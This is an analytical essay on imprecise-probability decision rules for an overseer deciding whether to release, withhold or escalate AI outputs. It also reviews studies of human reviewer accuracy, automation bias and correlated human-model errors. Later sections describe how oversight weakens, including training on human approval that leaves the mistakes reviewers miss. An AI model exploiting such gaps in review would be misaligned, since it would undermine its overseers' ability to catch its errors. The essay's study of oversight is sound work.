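Γ-maximin selects a response even when the overseer knows almost nothing about the evaluator. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance each use a different test to rule out responses based on the evidence, but they can leave more than one. The overseer then has to choose among the remaining responses on other grounds.

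### Best at some accuracy in the interval

E-admissibility keeps every option that has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the credal set (the E stands for expectation). Troffaes credits the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, writing in 1952, and to Isaac Levi. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends the rule by analogy with belief. People should not accept an option that is best under none of the probabilities they still regard as permissible, just as they should not judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible.

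In the overseer's problem, a response is E-admissible if the accuracy interval [l, u] reaches into the range of q where that response is best:

- Release stays if u is at least 0.956.
- Withholding stays if l is at most 0.4.
- Escalation stays if some value in [l, u] lies between 0.4 and 0.956.

The audit's Clopper–Pearson interval, [0.808, 0.978], extends past 0.956, so release and escalation are both E-admissible and withholding is not. If the interval were [0.808, 0.81], only escalation would be E-admissible. E-admissibility therefore distinguishes two cases that Γ-maximin treats alike.

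Evidence that narrows the interval can remove responses from the E-admissible set but cannot add any, because a response that is best somewhere in the smaller interval was already best somewhere in the larger one. Under E-admissibility, an overseer with no record starts with all three responses open and rules responses out as labels come in. Γ-maximin instead replaces one response with another. As the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.96, it selects withholding, then escalation, then release.

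### Maximality and the response that is never best

The second rule, maximality, removes an option only if the same other option has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the credal set. Walley is its best-known advocate. With the overseer's usual payoffs, it gives the same results as E-admissibility on every interval, because if a response isn't best anywhere in the interval, one of the other responses does better throughout.

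The two rules can disagree when review reduces the payoff so much that escalating is not the best response at any q. Suppose that an unsound release loses only L = 1, a sound one still gains b = 1, and a review reduces the payoff by k = 0.6. The middle region exists only while k is below bL/(b + L), which is now 0.5, so there is no middle region here. The expected payoff is 2q − 1 for releasing, q − 0.6 for escalating and 0 for withholding. The evidence puts q in [0.2, 0.9].

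| q | Release | Escalate | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

Escalation beats release when q is below 0.4, and it beats withholding when q is above 0.6. It never beats both at once, so it is not E-admissible. But neither release nor withholding beats it over the whole interval, so it is maximal.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain the difference with a committee of experts, each of whom holds one of the distributions. An option is E-admissible if at least one expert thinks it is the best of all. It is maximal if, for each rival, at least one expert prefers it to that rival, and these can be different experts. In the example, an expert who puts q at 0.3 prefers withholding to review and review to release, while one who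 puts q at 0.8 has the reverse order. Review is maximal, so the committee could end up paying for one even though no member thinks it is the best option.

Jansen and colleagues propose an intermediate criterion, under which an option passes if the experts who support it in its separate comparisons differ by no more than a chosen distance. The criterion is equivalent to E-admissibility when the distance is zero and to maximality when the distance is large enough. Here, escalation passes only if the distance, measured as a difference in q, is at least 0.2, the gap between 0.4 and 0.6. An overseer who dislikes both extremes can use the criterion to rank the options that fail E-admissibility by how far they miss it, though someone still has to choose the distance.

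### Interval dominance and its weakness

Interval dominance removes an option if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021) explain in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance* that it is enough to compare each option's upper expectation with the highest lower expectation, which belongs to the Γ-maximin option.

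Interval dominance can fail to eliminate a response that is worse at every q in the interval. Suppose that q lies in [0.93, 0.955], with the usual payoffs, L = 9 and k = 0.4. The whole interval is below the release threshold, so escalation beats release throughout, by 0.23 at the bottom and 0.005 at the top. But release has an upper expectation of 0.55 and escalation has a lower expectation of 0.53, so interval dominance keeps release. This comparison uses q = 0.955 for release and q = 0.93 for escalation, although the evaluator can have only one accuracy.

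The main advantage of interval dominance is that it needs little computation and little information. By Troffaes's count, it requires 2n lower and upper expectations for n options, while maximality requires n² − n. Both rules require six for three responses, but for a hundred options interval dominance requires 200 and maximality 9,900. Interval dominance never removes a maximal option, so it can serve as a quick first filter before a stricter rule. It also works when someone knows only the range of each option's payoff and not how the payoffs vary together.

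*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses interval dominance to decide when a language model should commit to an answer. Several adapters, which are small trained additions to a model, each assign a probability to every candidate answer. The lowest and highest probabilities an answer receives become its bounds. If only one answer survives, the model commits to it. Otherwise it presents all the survivors. The paper describes interval dominance as the most conservative of the standard rules. It also notes that adding an adapter can widen the bounds but never narrow them, so the number of surviving answers is comparable only between systems with the same number of adapters.

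### The rules on the same intervals

The table applies Γ-maximin, E-admissibility and interval dominance to five accuracy intervals, with the usual payoffs.

| Accuracy interval | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.97, 0.99] | Release | Release | Release |
| From the audit, [0.808, 0.978] | Escalate | Release or escalate | Release or escalate |
| [0.93, 0.955] | Escalate | Escalate | Release or escalate |
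| Very wide, [0.2, 0.98] | Withhold | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| After a flag, [0.321, 0.861] | Withhold | Escalate or withhold | Escalate or withhold |

The first row is the only one where all the rules give the same single response, so an overseer doesn't need to choose between them there. The fourth row shows how permissive the set-valued rules can be. They keep release as an option even though its expected payoff could be as low as −7, because it would be the best response if q were at least 0.956. An overseer who took "E-admissible" to mean "safe" could therefore release every output passed by an evaluator with no track record.

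In every row, the Γ-maximin response is also E-admissible, because with these payoffs it is the best response at q = l. In Troffaes's coin problem, where the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70, the Γ-maximin choice is not E-admissible.

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
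| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Γ-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Bet 4 fails every test because its highest expected gain, 2.30, is below the certain 2.35 from bet 5. Bet 6 passes only interval dominance. Bet 1 is better than bet 6 whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75, which covers the whole range, but the two bets' intervals of expected gain overlap. Bet 5 has the highest lower expectation, and no single other bet beats it across the whole range, but it is not the best bet at any probability in that range.

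Troffaes proves that some of these relations hold in general, once the gambler has discarded any bet that another bet matches or beats on every outcome and beats on at least one. Every E-admissible option is maximal, because if an option is the best under some distribution, no rival can beat it under all of them. Every maximal option survives interval dominance, because a rival whose lower expectation exceeded the option's upper expectation would beat it under every distribution. Every Γ-maximin option is maximal, because a rival that beat it under every distribution would have a greater lower expectation. But a Γ-maximin option need not be E-admissible, as bet 5 shows. Γ-maximax, the optimist's rule, chooses the option with the highest upper expectation, which is always E-admissible. Here that option is bet 2.

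### The argument against comparing options in pairs

Maximality and Γ-maximin compare options two at a time, while E-admissibility compares each option with all its rivals at once. Schervish and colleagues, including Seidenfeld and Levi, argue that pairwise comparison fails to rule out options that lose to a weighted lottery over their rivals but not to any single rival. They prove that if the credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, then for every option that is not E-admissible, some lottery over the E-admissible options beats it under every distribution in the set.

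In the example with L = 1 and k = 0.6, the lottery is a fair coin toss between releasing and withholding. Its expected payoff is

½(2q − 1) + ½ · 0 = q − 0.5

which exceeds the payoff from escalating, q − 0.6, by 0.1 at every q. The toss holds back half of the sound outputs and lets through half of the unsound ones. Each of these mistakes costs 1, so on average the toss costs 0.5 more than a perfect and free review would, whatever the share of sound outputs. The actual review costs 0.6. Troffaes gives the matching lottery for the coin problem. Taking bet 2 with probability 20 per cent and bet 3 with probability 80 per cent has an expected gain of 2.4 on either side of the coin, which beats the 2.35 from bet 5.

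Levi also objects that maximality discards information about payoff sizes. In his example, one bet wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, a second bet does the reverse, and a third option is to do nothing. The hypothesis could have any probability. At every probability, one of the bets has an expected gain of at least $5, so doing nothing is never best. If each bet instead wins $45 and loses $55, doing nothing is best when the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility excludes doing nothing in the first version and allows it in the second, but maximality keeps all three options in both.

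The overseer's problem has the same feature. If the cost of a review in the L = 1 example fell from 0.6 to 0.45, escalation would become the best response for q between 0.45 and 0.55. On the interval [0.2, 0.9], escalation would therefore become E-admissible, whereas it is maximal at both costs. Maximality would rule it out on that interval only if a review cost more than 0.8, even though escalation is never the best response when a review costs more than 0.5.

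Walley defends maximality by arguing that it agrees with E-admissibility if decision makers can choose any mixture of their options. Levi answers that such problems are the exception, and that someone who always had every mixture available could never face a choice between just two options. Schervish and colleagues add that the two rules can disagree even with mixtures if the credal set leaves out part of its boundary. In their three-state example, an option would tie for best only at one distribution that the set excludes. It is best under none of the remaining distributions, yet no mixture beats it under all of them. This matters for the theory, but it shouldn't trouble an overseer, because the intervals an auditor calculates include their endpoints.

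An overseer who won't toss coins over outputs has a better reply to the argument, based on regret. A response's regret is how far it falls short of the best response at the true q. In the L = 1 example, the largest regret is 0.6 for releasing (at q = 0.2), 0.8 for withholding (at q = 0.9) and 0.5 for escalating. Someone who wants to limit their largest regret and can't randomise therefore has a reason to escalate, even though escalating is never best. The coin toss has a largest regret of 0.4, so this reason holds only where the toss is unavailable. Software can usually toss a coin with almost no effort, so I think E-admissibility has the stronger case for large numbers of minor outputs.

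E-admissibility has its own drawback, which Levi acknowledges. An option can be admissible in every two-way choice but inadmissible when all the options are considered together. With L = 1 and k = 0.6, escalation is admissible against release alone and against withholding alone, but not against both. An organisation that chooses between release and escalation in one meeting, and between escalation and withholding in another, could keep escalation both times without noticing that it is not the best of the three responses at any accuracy. The overseer therefore has to list all the responses before applying the rule.

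### Choosing among the survivors

Set-valued rules can leave several responses open, but an overseer has to choose one. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), which is about whether further research is worth its cost, observes that E-admissibility and maximality return a set of policies and need an additional convention for selecting or reporting one. It also advises fixing the decision rule before seeing the results. That advice applies even more strongly to an overseer's tie-breaking method, because a team that is behind schedule could otherwise release the output in every unresolved case and truthfully say that the rule allowed it.

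Levi suggests, but does not require, a second test by security, in which the decision maker picks the E-admissible option whose worst case is best. The worst case can mean the lowest expected payoff or the worst possible outcome, and Levi leaves that choice open. He insists that the test is "not a counsel of pessimism", because the decision maker isn't pretending that the worst probability is the true one. Security is a further thing the decision maker may care about once the probabilities can't narrow the options any further.

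With the usual payoffs, the Γ-maximin response always survives the first stage, so a second-stage test by lowest expectation selects it on every interval. The two procedures differ in the earlier choice between following a verdict, reversing it and paying a human. Γ-maximin selects paying a human, but Levi's procedure rules that out in the first stage because, at every point in the interval, either following or reversing the verdict is better. It then selects following in the second stage, because the lowest expectation is 0.3 for following and 0.1 for reversing.

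If the overseer could only follow the verdict or ask the human, both options would be E-admissible, and the overseer would ask the human under the security test. Adding the option to reverse the verdict leads the overseer to follow the verdict instead, even though the overseer doesn't choose the new option. Levi accepts such changes. In his view, E-admissible options are not comparable in expected value, so choosing one does not rank it above the others, and a new option has no ranking to disturb. This position is consistent, but an overseer might find it hard to explain to a customer who received the wrong answer.

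Walley raised a different worry about security. Someone offered Levi's two $55 bets one at a time, each against the option of doing nothing, will turn both down, even though taking both would gain $10 for certain. Levi replies that anyone who expects both choices should consider them together, and that anyone who doesn't expect the second has nothing to worry about. An overseer makes thousands of related decisions and expects the later ones, so Levi's reply is a reason to set a policy for the whole stream of outputs rather than judge each one separately.

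A fixed default is simpler. The overseer ranks the responses in advance and takes the first one that survives. A single default isn't enough, because the evidence may rule it out and still leave two others, as it does with withholding on the audit interval. With the usual payoffs, the order withhold, escalate, release gives the same result as Γ-maximin on every interval. The order release, escalate, withhold gives the same result as Γ-maximax, so the overseer acts on the highest plausible accuracy. Two organisations that rank the responses differently could therefore adopt E-admissibility with the same evidence and payoffs, and one would release outputs that the other withheld.

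Jansen and colleagues propose choosing among the remaining responses by measuring how much of the credal set makes each one best. On the audit interval, this method selects escalation, which is best over a range of q about 0.148 wide, compared with only 0.022 for release. It also selects escalation on the flag interval, where the widths are 0.461 for escalation and 0.079 for withholding. But a wider range of q isn't necessarily more probable, and the comparison depends on the scale. If the overseer measured the audit interval in odds instead of q, the method would select release, which would cover odds from 21.5 to about 44, while escalation would cover odds from about 4 to 21.5. Jansen and colleagues fix the scale by measuring distances between probabilities, but an overseer who relies on the result is in effect treating equal widths of q as equally important. The method also doesn't account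 for the size of the losses, such as the loss of about 1.3 from releasing instead of escalating at the bottom of the audit interval.

### Handing every tie to a human

Under E-admissibility, escalation is one of three responses, with its own loss, and gets no special preference. Many people would break ties by asking a human, but "when in doubt, escalate" is an extra policy that the overseer adds, not something that imprecise probability recommends. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) makes a similar distinction about classifiers. In the standard design, a model first learns to answer yes or no, and engineers then apply a threshold below which it defers. The paper's own model instead learns "insufficient evidence" as a third answer from labelled examples.

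With the usual payoffs, the policy works well. An interval that leaves two responses open must contain 0.4 or 0.956, and escalation is among the best responses at both. Escalation therefore always survives, so sending a tie to a reviewer never means choosing a response that the evidence has excluded. On the flag interval, escalating does at most 0.08 worse than withholding and could do 0.46 better. An overseer with enough reviewers has good reason to prefer the policy there to Levi's security test, under which they would withhold the output.

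With L = 1 and k = 0.6, the same policy goes wrong. Release and withholding both survive on [0.2, 0.9], and an overseer who sends that tie to a reviewer picks the only response that E-admissibility has ruled out. Review is not the best response at any accuracy, and it always does worse than a coin toss between release and withholding. Each of those two is best at some accuracies in the interval, but having a reviewer settle the choice for a single output costs more than it is worth. The overseer can check for this before any verdicts arrive by comparing k with bL/(b + L). If k is larger, sending ties to a human needs some other justification.

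The label that a review produces may well have value. If it is worth more than 0.1, the net cost of a review falls below 0.5, and escalation becomes the best response for some values of q around one half. The overseer should then include that value in the payoffs, where others can question it, instead of leaving it implicit in a tie-breaking habit.

The payoffs assume that a human reviewer examines the output and finds out whether it is sound. A manager who has to choose between release and withholding using only the same bounds learns nothing new about q. Passing the decision to that manager may clarify who is accountable for it, but doesn't make it better informed.

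### The case for a rule that can fail to decide

E-admissibility and interval dominance may need a tie-breaking policy to reach a single answer, which Γ-maximin gives directly. The best reason to use them anyway is that a single answer hides how well the evidence supports it. Someone who sees "escalate" for both [0.93, 0.955] and the audit interval can't tell which decision rests on evidence and which on caution, or which one a more optimistic colleague could reasonably dispute.

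Chandler reports that defenders of imprecise probability argue that a set of probabilities represents suspended judgement better than any single probability does. E-admissibility keeps that suspended judgement in the decision, whereas a rule that always returns one option discards it. The overseer can then count the unresolved cases, see which threshold each interval crosses, and direct labelling effort there. For the audit interval, labelling should help establish whether q exceeds 0.956. For the flag interval, it should help establish whether q exceeds 0.4, which mostly means finding out how common defects are.

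People may also value an openly undecided answer for its own sake. In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza and colleagues (2026) suggest that a user may prefer a wrong prediction that names several classes to a wrong prediction that names only one, because the vagueness signals that the prediction is unreliable. This is a conjecture, not an experimental result. There is also little evidence so far on whether such signals improve what people do. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) criticizes researchers for seldom asking whether a credal set is useful for decisions and instead testing it on substitutes, such as how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

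A rule that leaves several responses open could also do harm if nobody resolves the ties. When an evaluator's interval is wide, most outputs may have two or three responses open, and busy staff will probably get into the habit of choosing the easiest. If that is release, Γ-maximin would have been safer. E-admissibility is therefore better suited to an organisation that records its ties and has agreed beforehand how to break them. Where an unsound release could do irreversible harm, that agreement should exclude release from every tie, even though the rule would allow it.

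## When the human reviewer's accuracy is also uncertain

The payoffs so far assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake, which is why escalation was the best response for every q between 0.4 and 0.956. Real reviewers hold back some sound outputs and approve some defective ones. Suppose that a reviewer judges an output correctly with probability h, whether or not the output is sound, and that the overseer releases what the reviewer approves and withholds the rest. A sound output then earns b only if the reviewer is right about it, and an unsound one loses L if the reviewer is wrong about it. The expected payoff of escalating becomes

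qhb − (1 − q)(1 − h)L − k

### How good a reviewer has to be

Escalating now does at least as well as withholding when

q ≥ (k + (1 − h)L) / (hb + (1 − h)L)

and releasing does at least as well as escalating when

q ≥ (hL − k) / (hL + (1 − h)b)

When h is 1, the thresholds reduce to the earlier ones, k/b and 1 − k/L. With the usual payoffs, the range in which escalation is best shrinks quickly as h falls.

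| Reviewer's accuracy h | Escalation is best for q between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 and 0.956 |
| 0.95 | 0.607 and 0.948 |
| 0.9 | 0.722 and 0.939 |
| 0.8 | 0.846 and 0.919 |
| Below 0.722 | No value of q |

The lower threshold moves much further than the upper one because escalating a doubtful output to a fallible reviewer can let a defective output into use, which incurs a loss of 9.

The limit of 0.722 comes from the point where a review has most to offer. At q = 0.9, releasing and withholding both have an expected payoff of 0, and escalating has one of 1.8h − 1.3, which is negative if h is below about 0.722. With other payoffs the limit is

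½ + k(b + L) / (2bL)

so even a free reviewer has to be right more than half the time.

A single h hides the difference between approving sound outputs and catching unsound ones. If a reviewer does these at different rates, escalation is best at some q only if

approval rate + catch rate − 1 > k(b + L) / (bL)

which is 0.444 here. The left side is Youden's J, the score that Fiedler used for judge models. A reviewer who approves every sound output therefore still has to catch more than 44 per cent of the defects.

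### Bounds on both accuracies

Suppose the audit puts the evaluator's accuracy q in [0.808, 0.978], and the evidence about the reviewer puts their accuracy h in [0.7, 0.9]. For a fixed h, the payoff from escalating rises with q at the rate hb + (1 − h)L. For a fixed q, it rises with h at the rate qb + (1 − q)L. Both rates are positive, so the payoff is lowest at q = 0.808 and h = 0.7, and highest at q = 0.978 and h = 0.9.

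| | h = 0.7 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.808 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| q = 0.978 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The worst case for escalating is now below 0, the value of withholding, so Γ-maximin withholds the output, whereas it escalated with a perfect reviewer. The rule would escalate again if the overseer could show that h is at least 0.84, which may take less work than narrowing the evaluator's interval.

E-admissibility permits all three responses. Releasing is best at q = 0.978 whatever h is, escalating is best when both accuracies are 0.9, and withholding is best when both are at their lower bounds. The earlier assumption of a perfect reviewer ruled out withholding.

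The change is larger for flagged outputs. With q in [0.321, 0.861] and a perfect reviewer, escalating did at most 0.08 worse than withholding, which was a good reason to send ties to a human. With the reviewer's accuracy h in [0.7, 0.9], escalating can do 2.0 worse than withholding and at most 0.25 better. If the upper bound on h is below 0.722, escalation isn't E-admissible on any interval, so an overseer who sends ties to that reviewer picks a response that the evidence has ruled out.

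### What reviewers catch

Recent experiments suggest that catch rates near the limit are common. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. They were therefore in much the same position as a reviewer given an output that an evaluator has passed. Of 71 such defects with a recorded outcome, they found and fixed 28, or 39 per cent. Even if they had approved every sound output, their J would have been 0.39, too low for escalation to be best at any q with the payoffs used here.

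The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. Confidence was a poor guide to success, since participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Time was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair, but a higher h probably also means a higher k.

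Human accuracy depends as much on the kind of error as on the kind of reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled the errors. Workers handled 66 to 68 per cent of the suggestions correctly. They caught 82 per cent of misprints and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. An evaluator that removes misprints before human review will therefore leave the errors that humans catch least often.

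Beck and colleagues also tested ways to make workers more accurate. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect. Asking workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

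Organisations without trusted answers often report how much their reviewers agree with each other instead of how accurate they are. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether a model's response broke a given rule. They agreed in 88.9 per cent of 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was much lower in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), where ten volunteers judged from text alone whether an AI system had really complied with its instructions. Their kappa was 0.13, and their majority vote recognised none of the 15 compliant responses, though the task was designed to be hard.

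The rate at which two reviewers agree puts an upper bound on their average accuracy. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so disagreement in 11.1 per cent of cases means that their average accuracy is at most about 94.4 per cent. Agreement gives no useful lower bound, because reviewers who always agree could be making the same mistakes. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when several people have seen the same AI suggestion.

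### When reviewer and evaluator make the same mistakes

The formula for escalation multiplies 1 − q by 1 − h, which assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to err when the evaluator has erred. This is doubtful, because both can err on a hard case, and reviewers who see the evaluator's verdict may be inclined to agree with it.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap between human and model errors on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, unsafe agent plans and attempts at deception. They collected judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer of three people per item. Without help, these groups of three were right on 62.5 per cent of the items, close to the 65.3 per cent of Sonnet, an Anthropic model. But they were right on only 36.7 per cent of the items that Sonnet got wrong. The participants had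 not seen Sonnet's answers, so the gap arises because the same items were hard for both, not because people deferred to the model.

When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong was 20.6 per cent. Their accuracy on the items it got right was 7.3 points higher than without help. This gain roughly offset the loss on the items Sonnet got wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed and would not have revealed the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions are observational. They also chose tasks on which both people and models make many errors. Reviewers can sometimes reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one, so practised reviewers may do better than these figures suggest.

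Other studies report similar overlaps between human and model errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast-cancer screening that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors in forecasting were positively correlated, and that prompting models to reason differently from people did not reliably change this. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) is an exception. It compared two fine-tuned models with a majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. Both sides were wrong on 20 pitches, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. But the experts were right on only 37, an accuracy too low for independence to make up for.

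The evidence that human reviewers lean on AI suggestions is strongest in medicine. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from a simulated AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using large language models. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent, and those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six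 cases scored 73.3 per cent. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70 per cent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Other studies report much lower rates of misplaced trust. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, while correct advice led them to correct an error in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The rates differ partly because the 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, whereas the radiologists' figures cover only cases where it was wrong. After a pass, the overseer needs the second kind of figure, because the reviewer's catch rate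 matters only when the evaluator has missed a defect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

### The worst case with unknown dependence

The cost of overlapping errors can be worked out from m, the probability that evaluator and reviewer are both wrong about a passed output. If q and h are their separate accuracies on passed outputs, both are right with probability q + h − 1 + m, and escalating has an expected payoff of

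(q + h − 1 + m)b − mL − k

Whenever L exceeds b, the payoff falls as m rises, because more overlap increases the loss by more than it increases the first term. If the evaluator's and the reviewer's errors are independent, m is (1 − q)(1 − h). If nothing is known about how their errors are related, m could be as large as the smaller of 1 − q and 1 − h.

At the bottom corner, where q = 0.808 and h = 0.7, independence gives m = 0.058 and a payoff of −0.35. If the errors overlap as much as possible, m rises to 0.192 and the payoff falls to −1.43. Releasing the output without review is better, at −0.92, because the reviewer misses every defect, blocks some sound outputs and still has to be paid. At q = 0.808, a reviewer known to be right 90 per cent of the time would justify escalation under independence, with a payoff of 0.15, but the worst case is −0.49. For escalation to be the Γ-maximin response,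 the lower bound on h would have to be about 0.955, compared with 0.84 under independence.

Complete overlap between human and model errors is an extreme assumption, but a realistic amount of overlap already causes most of the loss in payoff. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors. With that correlation, the payoff at the bottom corner is −0.94. When both accuracies are 0.9, the same correlation reduces the payoff of a review from 0.32 to 0.02.

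An overseer can replace the assumption with a measurement. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes a paired-error audit, in which the evaluator and reviewer judge the same cases and someone compares both sets of judgments with trusted answers. The proposal is conceptual and reports no data, and the audit has to be repeated whenever the AI system changes. On a smaller scale, the overseer could collect defects that the evaluator has already passed, mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work and measure the share that the reviewers catch. That share already reflects the overlap between the evaluator's and reviewers' errors, so the overseer doesn't need to estimate m separately.

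### Review load

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on how many outputs the overseer escalates. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle. It cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. If overloaded reviewers hand their work to a model, their errors will probably overlap more with the evaluator's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and models.

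In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts gave in to wrong advice about as often with time pressure as without it, but their errors were larger under pressure. Reviewers may also catch fewer defects after seeing good outputs. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjustment for difficulty.

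Faster review isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Such a tool lowers k without changing h.

The overseer should therefore bound the human reviewer's accuracy, h, under the workload that the policy will create, not that of a pilot. If escalating more outputs lowers h from 0.9 to 0.8, the range of q in which escalation is best shrinks by about two thirds, and many of the outputs in the longer queue should no longer be escalated.

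### Systems more capable than their reviewers

People defer more to an AI output as it becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the work of AI agents that do safety research to become harder to check. They argue that training these agents on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents don't intend any sabotage. The agents' errors may also look unlike human ones, and people may be unable to evaluate some of their arguments at all.

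Suppose a reviewer would catch 90 of 100 defects, and training removes 81 of those 90 but none of the other 10. The reviewer then catches only 9 of the remaining 19, or 47 per cent. If the reviewer also approves 95 per cent of sound outputs, J falls from 0.85 to 0.42, below the limit of 0.444. The outputs are safer on average, but review is no longer the best response at any q.

Human reviewers' errors also affect the evaluator's interval, because the trusted answers used to calculate it usually come from people. If auditors catch 47 per cent of defects and never raise a false alarm, the 4 defects they found among 50 outputs imply about 8.5 real ones, and q is nearer 0.83 than 0.92. The sampling interval doesn't account for this error.

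Instead of using an ordinary review, an overseer can change what people see or what they have to judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that fact-checkers relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its label, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, notes that hiding the AI's scores from people keeps them from anchoring on those scores but leaves them without support. She prefers to have experts decide what information matters and let the AI check only whether an output contains it. This approach suits questions whose criteria people can write down in advance.

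Splitting a task into parts that people can check has had mixed results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using lay raters on items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not rise on three deception tests. On those tests, the model had split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

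Another option is to collect human and AI judgements separately and combine them, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests. On Shi and colleagues' items, always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent, but nobody knows in advance which source is right. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence signals and models, even the best routing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the model alone, a gain too small for their study to distinguish from chance.

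Bowkis and colleagues see two leading approaches for work that people can't judge reliably. Developers can train a system on tasks that people can check and try to predict how it will behave on the rest, or they can use AI to break hard judgements into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues regard both as unsolved, partly because the pieces of evidence share assumptions and can fail together. A mechanical check can replace the reviewer when an output has a clear criterion of success, as a mathematical proof does. However, the silent defects in the coding study had all passed their checks.

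Any of these substitutes can replace the reviewer in the formula, with its own cost, bounds on h and overlap with the evaluator's errors. If nobody can supply trusted answers to test the substitutes against, Γ-maximin leads to withholding the output, because withholding is the only response whose payoff doesn't depend on anyone's accuracy.

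## Tested AI judges that accept or abstain by a confidence bound

The records and payoffs in the overseer's problem are invented, but researchers have built and tested AI judges that work on a similar principle. A verdict stands if labelled data show that the judge's error rate is low enough, and otherwise the judge abstains. The tests measure how many verdicts a judge can keep under a given limit on errors. The user sets that limit, whereas an overseer can work it out from the payoffs.

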